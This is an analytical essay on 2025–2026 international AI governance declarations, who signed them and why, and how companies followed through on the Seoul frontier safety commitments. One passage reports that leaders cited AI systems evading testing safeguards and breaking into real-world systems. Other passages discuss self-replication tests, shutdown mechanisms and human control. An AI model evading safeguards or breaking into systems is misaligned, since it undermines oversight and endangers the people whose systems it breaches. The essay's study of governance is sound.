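Word counts are a crude measure, because the New Delhi text covers some of these subjects in other terms. It has a passage on energy-efficient AI, and much of it is about making AI affordable for poorer countries. On safety, one sentence seems to echo the Bletchley declaration. Governments affirmed in 2023 that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent", and in 2026 they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important".

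The wording was ready well before the summit. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a working paper of 10 February, contains the same text as the final declaration apart from small corrections, with "A", "B" and "C" in place of the endorsing countries. Governments therefore had at least eleven days to study the text but no official list of who else would endorse it.

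### What the Americans said there

Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, spoke on 20 February, the day before India published the declaration. He told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and added that the Trump administration had said this many times (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

He criticised the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance by name for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". The Paris signatories had promised to start this dialogue, but the New Delhi text doesn't mention it. He also told governments that putting their own people first did not mean joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed national self-determination. The next day the United States was listed as a signatory to the New Delhi declaration, which many people would call purely symbolic.

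Kratsios wanted rules for particular sectors and uses, and a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property, because he believed the public would otherwise not trust AI. But he thought such rules had to be local.

Most of the speech was a sales pitch for American AI, and the title of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also emphasises exports. Kratsios offered other countries American chips, models and data centres that they could run under their own control. He announced new financing through several US agencies, a corps of technical volunteers within the Peace Corps, a programme to fit foreign companies' products into American AI systems, and an initiative on standards for AI agents.

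The Brookings commentary *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the American endorsement "might reveal some openness to voluntary and non-binding cooperation", even though the administration rejects binding rules and new international bodies. This is plausible, but the endorsement alone is weak evidence. A government with no interest in even voluntary cooperation could also have endorsed the text, since "taking note" of a voluntary charter doesn't involve using it. The standards initiative is better evidence because somebody has to staff it, though Kratsios wanted industry to lead that work.

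Kratsios's timing also limited what others could infer from the American signature. The news agency AFP reported his rejection of global governance before the leaders' statement, in a story the Daily Tribune ran as *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). By the time the list came out, officials in other countries knew the American position and could assume that their counterparts knew it too.

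### Why the refusers came back

The New Delhi text was weaker than the Paris one, India had replaced France as lead host, and either of the two governments that refused to sign in Paris may have changed its policy. All of this happened within a year, so it is impossible to isolate a single cause, but some explanations fit one country better than the other.

The changes to the text explain much of the United States' return. The Americans had reportedly objected in Paris to "inclusive", "sustainable" and the stress on multilateral bodies. A year later, the New Delhi text omitted both words, the UN dialogue and any mention of governance, and governments promised to work together "while respecting national sovereignty". These changes dealt thoroughly with the reported objections, but it is unclear whether India made them to win over Washington. The Council's working paper describes its draft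 as "revised" but does not identify who asked for the revisions.

The host probably mattered as well. During the Paris summit, the United States was quarrelling with the EU over technology regulation and tariffs, so a French-led declaration was convenient to refuse. By the New Delhi summit, it was trying to win India as a partner. Fortune (2026) reported that India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, on the sidelines of the summit, after friction over its purchases of Russian oil. It would have been awkward for the United States to refuse to endorse India's declaration in the same week.

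However, India had also co-chaired the Paris summit, and that did not persuade the Americans to sign. They had also tried to change the Paris wording, which would have been pointless if they objected only to the host. The two explanations complement each other. A wish to please India would be enough to get the Americans to sign a text they found unobjectionable, but perhaps not one that endorsed the UN dialogue.

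A change in American policy explains the refusal in Paris better than it explains the return in New Delhi. Joe Biden's administration had endorsed the Bletchley text, which uses "inclusive" more often than the Paris statement does, and Trump's administration refused to sign the Paris statement within weeks of taking office. But Trump was still president during the New Delhi summit, and his administration's language about global governance had, if anything, hardened. Vance had asked for international regimes that would foster AI, while Kratsios rejected global governance outright. The export programme had developed in the meantime, giving the United States a commercial reason to be friendly at summits. Kratsios presented the change as everyone else's, praising the summits for going from safety to action to impact and tracing the shift in the conversation to Vance's speech in Paris.

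Britain's return is harder to explain. If it refused to sign in Paris because the statement was unclear about governance and weak on national security, it should have objected even more to the New Delhi text. That text does not discuss governance or mention national security, and it favours voluntary, industry-led measures for the security of AI systems.

The government could reply that a declaration which leaves out governance can't be unclear about it, and that Britain had other ways to pursue safety. Brookings mentions that Britain released a new edition of the International AI Safety Report before the summit. The reasons Downing Street gave in 2025 may also have been incomplete, and signing may have become easy once Washington was signing too. Britain has now been on the same side as the United States at every summit, including Paris, where it denied that its decision had anything to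 do with the Americans. This is consistent with Britain following the United States, but also with the two governments often wanting the same things.

### What a pessimist in 2025 would have got wrong

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit declaration in February 2025, but within a year both had returned to signing in New Delhi. A mid-sized country that skipped New Delhi because it expected the leading AI power to stay away would have missed a meeting at which the Americans offered finance and technology. Despite the European officials' doubts, the series has continued and has hosts until 2028.

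She would have been right to expect the United States to oppose binding international rules. In the earlier example of 200 states, a refusal lowered the estimated chance that a state would accept binding governance from 50% to 20%. If she had lowered her estimate for the United States similarly, the New Delhi signature would have given her almost no reason to raise it again, because governments with widely differing views on AI governance also signed.

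Whether the United States signs the next declaration is a separate question from its underlying policy. It refused to sign the Paris declaration and endorsed the New Delhi one without becoming noticeably more or less willing to accept limits on its companies. It has also reversed earlier refusals to join international agreements and declarations, so its refusal to sign one declaration was not a reliable guide to whether it would sign the next.

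She should have changed her estimates less in response to the British refusal. The British government had complained that the declaration was not clear enough on governance, and a government that sincerely makes this complaint may be quite willing to join a stronger agreement. She could have learned more from whether Britain introduced the compulsory testing that Kyle had promised.

The 86 countries that signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026 had little reason to refuse it, so their signatures did not show that the major powers were converging on common rules. A text that some governments had a reason to refuse would better show who would accept such rules. The Paris Call for AI safety and security, which came out on 9 November 2026 with far fewer signatories, may be closer to such a text.

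## Smaller groups of signatories and deals outside the summits

Ninety countries signed the New Delhi declaration, partly because it required nothing of them. Between July and November 2026, governments could also choose among four texts that came from outside the AI summits and had far fewer signatories. Governments that did not sign one of these texts often signed another.

| Text | Date in 2026 | Led by | Governments on the list | Notable absences |
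|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization | 16 July | China | 29 countries | United States |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September | Finland and Norway | 20 countries and the European Commission | United States, China, United Kingdom, France, Japan, India |
| Paris Call for AI safety and security | 9 November | France | 9 countries, alongside AI companies | United States, China, Germany |
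| San Francisco Declaration (Pax Silica) | Mid-November | United States | 10 countries | China, all EU members |

### China's organisation in Shanghai

Only the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is based on a treaty. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, reported that 29 countries signed the founding agreement on the eve of Shanghai's World AI Conference. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, but until the ceremony no country had formally announced that it would join.

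Ten of the founding members are in Africa and 12 are in Asia. The others include three Latin American countries (Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela) and three European ones (Belarus, Russia and Serbia). If China is not one of the 12, adding it brings the count to 29, which would account for all the founding members and mean that neither the United States nor any EU country is among them.

Signing a treaty is usually a more serious step than endorsing a declaration, and an organisation with a headquarters needs money and staff. But a state can join one without accepting any limits on AI. China says WAICO will promote cooperation and global governance, which could appeal both to governments that want safety rules and to those that mainly want cheap models and training for their engineers. The list of states that joined does not show why each one did.

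Countries could join WAICO and still take part in the summits. Brazil, which joined WAICO, had already endorsed the declarations from Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi.

### The call from Finland and Norway

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched their call during the UN General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders. They pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and broken into real-world systems.

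The text, which appears in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain levels of capability.

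None of the summit declarations proposed such an institution. Still, a government could sign the call without changing anything at home, because exploring an institution does not require founding one, and testing becomes mandatory only when someone passes a law.

The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and the Netherlands, as well as Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Most signed through a president or prime minister, while Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates signed through their foreign ministers.

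Türkiye is the most surprising signatory, because it had endorsed neither the Paris statement of 2025 nor the New Delhi declaration. South Africa is also missing from the Indian embassy in Belgrade's copy of the New Delhi list. Both countries then signed a more demanding text, so neither absence was a sign of indifference to AI governance. They may have found the New Delhi declaration too weak, or their officials may have missed a deadline.

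The organisers left the call open for other leaders to endorse, but it is unclear whether the list grew in the first few days. The Finnish version of 21 September lists 20 countries and the European Commission. The next day, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, or somebody may have counted people instead of countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and the Finnish version therefore already listed 21 national leaders and ministers.

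### Who signed the Paris Call, and when

President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, joined by video, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Companies and governments both signed the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which had not happened with the main declarations at Bletchley or Seoul. The declaration lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. According to a note, the statement is open to new endorsements "and is being updated".

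By the next morning the list had changed. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the total to nine countries, and gives 9 November as the date they all signed. It lists only nine companies, leaving out the Japanese firm Sakana AI. Sakana may have withdrawn, but the Dutch copy also leaves out the civil society groups, so somebody may just have edited the list differently. Stanciuc's article still counted six countries that evening, hours after the Dutch page went up.

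Even the wording varied between the published copies. In the Canadian copy, the signatories agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch copy and the host's own version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add verification. The word was probably a late addition, since Ottawa published its page about an hour before the Élysée did. It matters because verification would let states check on one another, though the text doesn't specify who would do the checking.

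Ordinary paperwork is a likelier explanation for the three extra countries in a day than a cascade, in which early signatures persuade other governments to join. Prime Minister Andy Burnham took part in the meeting, but the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), released that afternoon, doesn't mention signing. His officials may still have been clearing the text, or he may have preferred to talk about his plans for the G20 group of large economies, which take up much of the release.

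### What the signatories promised and what critics found missing

The Paris Call's signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They were particularly concerned about cyberattacks, about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and about humans losing control of AI. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Policymakers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

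The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise is one of the more specific commitments in any of the texts, because a company either can stop a model or can't, but outsiders would struggle to check whether a company has kept it.

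Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak, and added that it sets no shared limits on risk. The text supports this criticism. Developers will back independent evaluation only where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives outside testers a few days with a model before release could continue to do only that. All signatories also committed to strict compliance with safety standards, but national authorities will set or recognise those standards, so the commitment would require little in a country where they are weak.

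At Seoul, companies had agreed that in the extreme case they would not develop or deploy a model that crossed their own risk thresholds. The Paris Call mentions those commitments approvingly but contains no similar promise.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or China. Macron still wrote on social media that the meeting had obtained commitments "de tous" (from everyone). A reader who saw only his post or a picture of the video call could easily have assumed that the United States had agreed.

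Fifteen of the 20 countries on the September list, including Germany, Australia, Spain and Singapore, are also missing from the Paris Call. They had recently signed a text that went further in some ways, so they are unlikely to have found the Call too demanding. The meeting had only about 50 participants, many of them company executives and researchers, so most of these governments were probably not there.

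### The American supply chain declaration

The United States launched Pax Silica in 2025 to build secure supply chains for AI. A year later, it signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

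The ten governments want to protect the goods, software, materials and knowledge needed to build advanced AI, along with the ports, communications and energy supplies that production depends on. The US State Department also plans joint working groups on AI applications, supply chains and security, according to Sputnik's *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency. The aim is to keep technology from leaking to outsiders, not to restrain the companies that build it.

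Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, accused the ten governments that signed the declaration of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. A report by the Indian news agency PTI, published as Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), also linked the agreement to competition with China.

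This agreement involves more money than either of the safety texts. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but questions how the governments will finance and monitor them. If the governments provide the money, that will be better evidence of their commitment than their signatures.

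Some countries wanted to belong to both kinds of group. Australia, Singapore and the Emirates had signed the September call, and Britain and Japan had signed the Paris Call a week earlier. Norway, which co-led the September call, joined Pax Silica in May but isn't one of the ten signatories of the San Francisco text. Its trade minister, Cecilie Myrseth, said in the Norwegian Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries' *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) that membership might give Norwegian companies better access to advanced technology.

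### Whether Britain endorsed the September call

Britain had not signed the call by 22 September, when campaigners were pressing it to, according to *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026). It seems never to have joined. On 12 November the British and Norwegian ministers for AI and digital policy signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), agreeing to share methods for testing AI and to look for ways in which "UK and Norwegian initiatives" could reinforce each other. The statement does not mention the call, though it would have been a natural place to record an endorsement.

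Britain came closest with the Paris Call, which names the September text among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation. That wording praises the September text but doesn't commit Britain to supporting mandatory testing or a new institution.

At the UN, the day after Finland and Norway launched their call, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" that would use its 2027 G20 presidency to draw up a single set of global principles and standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. By 30 November he was calling the plan the "Manchester Compact", and in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) he proposed four guardrails for it: people keep control of AI and can intervene when it goes wrong, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check their work, and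 bad actors can't get hold of the technology.

Much of this overlaps with the September call, which suggests Britain stayed out at least partly because it wanted to lead its own negotiation. But the four guardrails don't include an international institution, so Britain may have disagreed with that part of the call. It may also have been wary of Washington. Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'* that Burnham announced a defence partnership on AI with the United States in the same UN speech, while pushing for global rules that President Trump rejects.

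Britain signed the Paris Call, a text on AI safety, but the United States did not. The two countries had made the same choice at every AI summit, including in 2025, when both refused to sign. Britain's signature casts some doubt on the suspicion that it simply follows the Americans.

Britain's ambitions call for some caution because it was asking other countries for common standards before it had settled its domestic ones. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop frontier language models in Britain, so he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is different from being forbidden to train.

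### Washington and Beijing make their own arrangement

On 26 September, after a three-day visit to Washington by President Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Neither country had signed the call launched five days earlier. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they might stop disputes from escalating.

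An incident channel could be useful if, for example, an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital network in the other. The second country's government would want to know quickly whether the breach was an accident or an act of war, and a phone call could help more than a declaration with 90 signatories. But the channel only helps governments respond after something goes wrong, whereas the September call is mostly about testing models beforehand.

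The agreement also came within days of Trump's speech to the UN, in which he said he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence". He evidently saw no contradiction, and there is little, because a president can refuse to let other countries regulate his country's companies and still want a way to reach Beijing in an emergency.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Trump was attending a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report includes no remark about AI from Trump. It says the two sides agreed to map out an action plan for their overall relationship, which might still include cooperation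 on AI.

Xi's words closely resemble the statement in the call he hadn't signed that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Burnham used almost the same wording eleven days later. The principle is evidently easy to agree with, but governments differ over who should check that people are in control and which meeting should decide this.

### What a missing name predicts

The six most prominent governments absent from the September call all joined other arrangements, so their absence did not mean that they rejected cooperation on AI.

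| Missing from the September call | Other AI agreements, July to November 2026 | Signed the Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| China | WAICO; incident channel with the United States | No |
| France | Paris Call | Yes |
| India | San Francisco Declaration | No |
| Japan | Paris Call; San Francisco Declaration | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Paris Call; San Francisco Declaration; statement with Norway | Yes |
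| United States | San Francisco Declaration; incident channel with China | No |

France, Japan and Britain signed another text on frontier safety seven weeks later, so their absence in September is weak evidence that they lacked interest in the subject. They may still have objected to the content. The September text called for mandatory testing before release and for work on an international institution. In Paris in November, governments and companies agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. A government that disliked compulsory testing or a new institution could have declined the first text and signed the second, even if it had no view about who should host.

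Absence from the call was a better guide to the United States' position. Every agreement in its row leaves American developers free from outside checks, and in February its delegation had rejected global governance of AI outright. It is willing to cooperate on supply chains and emergencies, and it attends other countries' meetings, but it signed neither of the year's two texts on frontier safety. India's position is harder to judge because a country can join a supply chain agreement whatever it thinks of safety rules. China has at least called for coordination on safety, but neither WAICO's broad aims nor a sentence from Xi shows that it would let foreigners test its models.

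These six stand out because they are powerful. More than 160 other UN members were also missing from the call, and many may never have received an invitation.

The more lists of signatories there are, the less an observer can learn from a state's absence from any one of them. In the earlier example, 90 of 200 states signed a moderate text. Of those 90, 70 were willing to accept binding rules, and a state that didn't sign had a 27% chance of being willing. Suppose a rival text now draws away half of the willing signatories and half of the unwilling ones. The first text then has 45 signatories, 35 of them willing, so a signature is as informative as before. But the 155 states that didn't sign it now include 65 willing ones, so the chance that any one of them is willing rises to 42%. An observer who checks both lists can avoid this problem, because a state on neither list still has a 27% chance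 of being willing.

This works only if the lists cover the same subject. Treating the San Francisco Declaration as a substitute for the September call would make India and the United States look more open to safety rules than their signatures justify.

### Small groups or broad ones

The best argument for a small group is that few governments and companies control frontier AI. A scheme for testing new models needs the cooperation of the developers and of the countries where they work. OpenAI and Anthropic can at least open their own models to evaluators, which ninety governments without a frontier developer cannot do. By the same reasoning, the most important signatories missing from the Paris Call are Google, Meta, the United States and China, and a few dozen more governments would not make up for their absence.

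A small group can also ask more of its members, because it doesn't need wording that everyone can accept, but it might not do so. The Paris Call has fewer than half as many countries as the September call, and its wording on testing is more cautious. Its list is short at least partly because the meeting was small, so the length isn't evidence that the text was hard to sign.

When a major power leads a small group, the other major power is likely to see the group as hostile. China reacted this way to Pax Silica, and many in Washington would presumably see a Chinese-led organisation with Russia and Belarus among its founders in much the same way. If each power builds a group around itself, members may find it easier to agree with one another but harder to agree on rules that cover both powers' companies. The September call avoided this because two mid-sized countries led it and it attracted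 signatories from Africa, the Gulf and Central Asia. It also promised not to widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. It is the best example so far of a fairly demanding text with varied support, though neither of the leading AI powers signed it.

Splitting into groups can also leave each group too small to keep its members. Suppose ten states would all join a single testing scheme, but five of them would join only with at least six partners. If the ten divide evenly between two schemes, each state has only four partners. Those five states drop out, and others may follow as membership falls. Broad lists of signatories reduce this risk by keeping the states together, but the text they sign is weaker.

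One compromise is to start with a small group and a demanding text, then let others join. Both safety texts of 2026 were open to new signatories, though neither had gained many in its first days. Offering benefits to members could attract others faster. Norway hoped for better access to technology through Pax Silica, and Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute.

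However, benefits can also attract unreliable states, as the political scientist Lisa Martin's model of joining institutions helps to explain. In the earlier example, reliable states gained 5 from joining and unreliable states gained only 3, so a burden of 4 kept out only the unreliable ones. If every member also receives chips or funding worth 2, an unreliable state gains 5 and joins too. The group grows, but membership no longer shows which states can be trusted. A benefit that only a cooperative state would value, such as help with testing its own models, should attract fewer unreliable states.

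Britain's plan for the G20 takes the opposite approach, since the United States, China and India all belong to the group. The AI Security Institute intends to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and the negotiations will continue in 2027, the year of the Geneva summit. If Trump still opposes global rules then, Burnham will have to choose between a compact weak enough for the United States to sign and a stronger one without the United States.

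## What signatories did afterwards

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the easiest summit text to compare with later conduct, because each company that signed them in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The ministers in Seoul also hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready by then.

### What the companies had to publish

The forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* contains the full text of the commitments. Each company has to set thresholds for intolerable risks, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to check its conduct, which makes their involvement optional.

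The post's author welcomed the commitments but thought people paid almost no attention to what existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. If a company published a nearly meaningless framework, people might not notice.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) that three of the first 16 signatories had detailed policies before they signed: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's policy dates from September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. These three companies would have met the basic requirement without going to Seoul.

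### How many companies published a framework

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the first 16 companies just after the 10 February 2025 deadline. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the group's press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, reports that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, uses the same results to class six companies as fully compliant, four as partly compliant and six as falling short.

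Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before the deadline, according to MLex (2025). That brought the total number of signatories to 20. In March, METR (2025) counted twelve published policies, all from signatories, including Nvidia and Magic.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online index, names the other eight. Six had published nothing that qualified: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on users' devices.

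The two groups' counts, ten failures out of 16 and eight out of 20, differ because the groups asked different questions. The Midas Project graded what companies had written, while METR counted suitable documents. On METR's index, six of the original 16 companies have no suitable document, and the Midas Project also failed six companies.

The total was still twelve in December 2025, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. They concluded that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had failed to honour the commitment.

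The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, covers only seven of the 20 companies. Five had published frameworks and since updated them. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had no framework, and the institute advised Mistral to publish a "full" one.

IBM may since have published thresholds for severe risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a survey from November, cites an IBM document called "Trustworthy AI at Scale: IBM's AI Safety and Governance Framework". The title doesn't show whether the document sets such thresholds. If it does, 13 of the 20 signatories have now published them.

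| Date of evidence | Source | Signatories covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before signing in May 2024 | METR | 16 | 3 already had a policy |
| February 2025 | Midas Project | 16 | 6 complied, 4 partly complied, 6 fell short |
| March 2025 | METR | 20 | 12 had published |
| December 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | 20 | 12 had published |
| June 2026 | Future of Life Institute | 7 | 5 had published, 1 had not and 1 had no full framework |

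*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study by the research group SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks and found a median of about 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would still have scored only 54%. Many promises were so vague that the researchers struggled to tell whether a company had kept them, a concern raised earlier in the forum post.

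Outsiders know even less about what happens inside the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated two frameworks as substantially implemented, but it relied on the companies' own survey answers. The institute couldn't tell how much of two other frameworks the companies had put into practice.

### Companies that did not sign

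Companies that already planned to write a framework had more reason to sign, so these counts don't show how many of the twelve would have published one without signing anything.

The best way to separate the two effects would be to compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign. The Future of Life Institute's index allows a small comparison of this kind because two of its nine companies are not signatories. The grades in the table cover only safety frameworks and come from a panel of seven outside experts.

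| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Framework by June 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | Not a full one | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |

In China, signing made no visible difference. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by December 2025, and Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not signed, still had none by the following June. Z.ai, a signatory, got the same grade as Alibaba. Most of the six Western companies in the table published a framework, but all six had signed, so the table has no Western non-signatories to compare them with.

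The Chinese companies that didn't sign the Seoul commitments aren't a clean comparison group either, because many made similar promises at home. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu and ByteDance, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, noted that the language closely resembled the Seoul text. It hoped that more Chinese companies would also sign the Seoul commitments and help align the industry's practices. MiniMax and 01.AI did sign the Seoul commitments, but neither then published a framework.

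A company can also test its models without telling anyone. Zhang and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek tested whether its models could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks but didn't disclose the results. They also cite a survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. The lack of a public framework is therefore better evidence that a company is secretive than that it is careless.

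At least one developer that did not sign in Seoul has published detailed thresholds. In July 2025 the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a framework with "yellow lines", which give early warning of a danger, and "red lines", which can stop a model's development or release. One red line covers models that make it easier to obtain and spread harmful biological agents. The two organisations meant the framework as an example for other developers, and a second version followed in July 2026.

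The timing is better evidence that signing had some effect. Three of the twelve policies were older than the Seoul commitments. Naver and Magic published theirs in the summer of 2024, though Magic didn't sign until the following February, and the other seven had appeared by March 2025. No more appeared in the next nine months. If companies had published only when it suited them, the dates would probably have been more spread out. The deadline seems at least to have hurried some of them, though rivals publishing at the same time may have had the same effect.

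### Promises to stop

The strongest promise in the Seoul text was that signatories would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds, whatever their competitors did. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning that a company that stops alone may only let less careful ones get ahead. Zhang and colleagues quote METR's policy director, who feared a "frog-boiling effect" in which risk rises gradually without setting off an alarm.

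The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". The institute campaigns for stricter controls, so it has an interest in this finding, but Anthropic announced its own change.

It is debatable whether these changes break the Seoul commitments. The text lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did. But that passage applies to how companies meet the commitments, and a company that drops the promise to stop has changed what it will do in the case the promise was written for.

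Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause that many companies would join at once. According to the Future of Life Institute, such a pause would require several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop simultaneously on identical and verifiable terms. In threshold models, a company that promised to stop alone had a participation threshold of zero, meaning it didn't need others to join, and it now has a high one. If every major developer takes this position, they may all be willing to pause without any of them going first. The 2024 signatures didn't prevent this, perhaps because nobody could check that the others would stop too.

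### What became of the shared thresholds

The governments' promise about thresholds was weaker than the UK government suggested when it announced that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds".

The text of the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024) is worded more cautiously. Ministers only "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers on identifying thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit.

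Some of this work took place between August and October 2024, when the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, consulted the public and surveyed 166 experts. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports the findings but acknowledges that it remains unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

On 7 February 2025 the OECD and Britain's AI Safety Institute held a two-hour session near Paris as an official side event of the summit. The programme in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) mentions the Seoul ministers' ambition and lists speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency.

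The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises what participants discussed. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing. Some participants doubted that anyone could calculate such a figure for frontier AI, which changes constantly, has many uses and has caused few incidents to learn from. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The session ended with open questions, including what should happen if a model crosses a threshold.

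The Paris statement, issued four days later, didn't mention thresholds. The companies' promises also got little attention. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticised the organisers for leaving follow-up on the Seoul frameworks out of the summit programme.

The ministers had announced an ambition, so it would be an overstatement to say they broke their word. But signing did not reliably show which countries would work on thresholds. Britain helped to organise the session on thresholds and then refused to sign the Paris statement, while France signed both texts and chose a summit agenda with little room for the subject.

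### The International AI Safety Report

The same ministers also looked forward to a full edition of the scientific report on AI safety before the Paris summit, and this time they got it. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces the report to a process governments started at Bletchley. An interim version came out for Seoul, and the first full edition appeared on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit opened.

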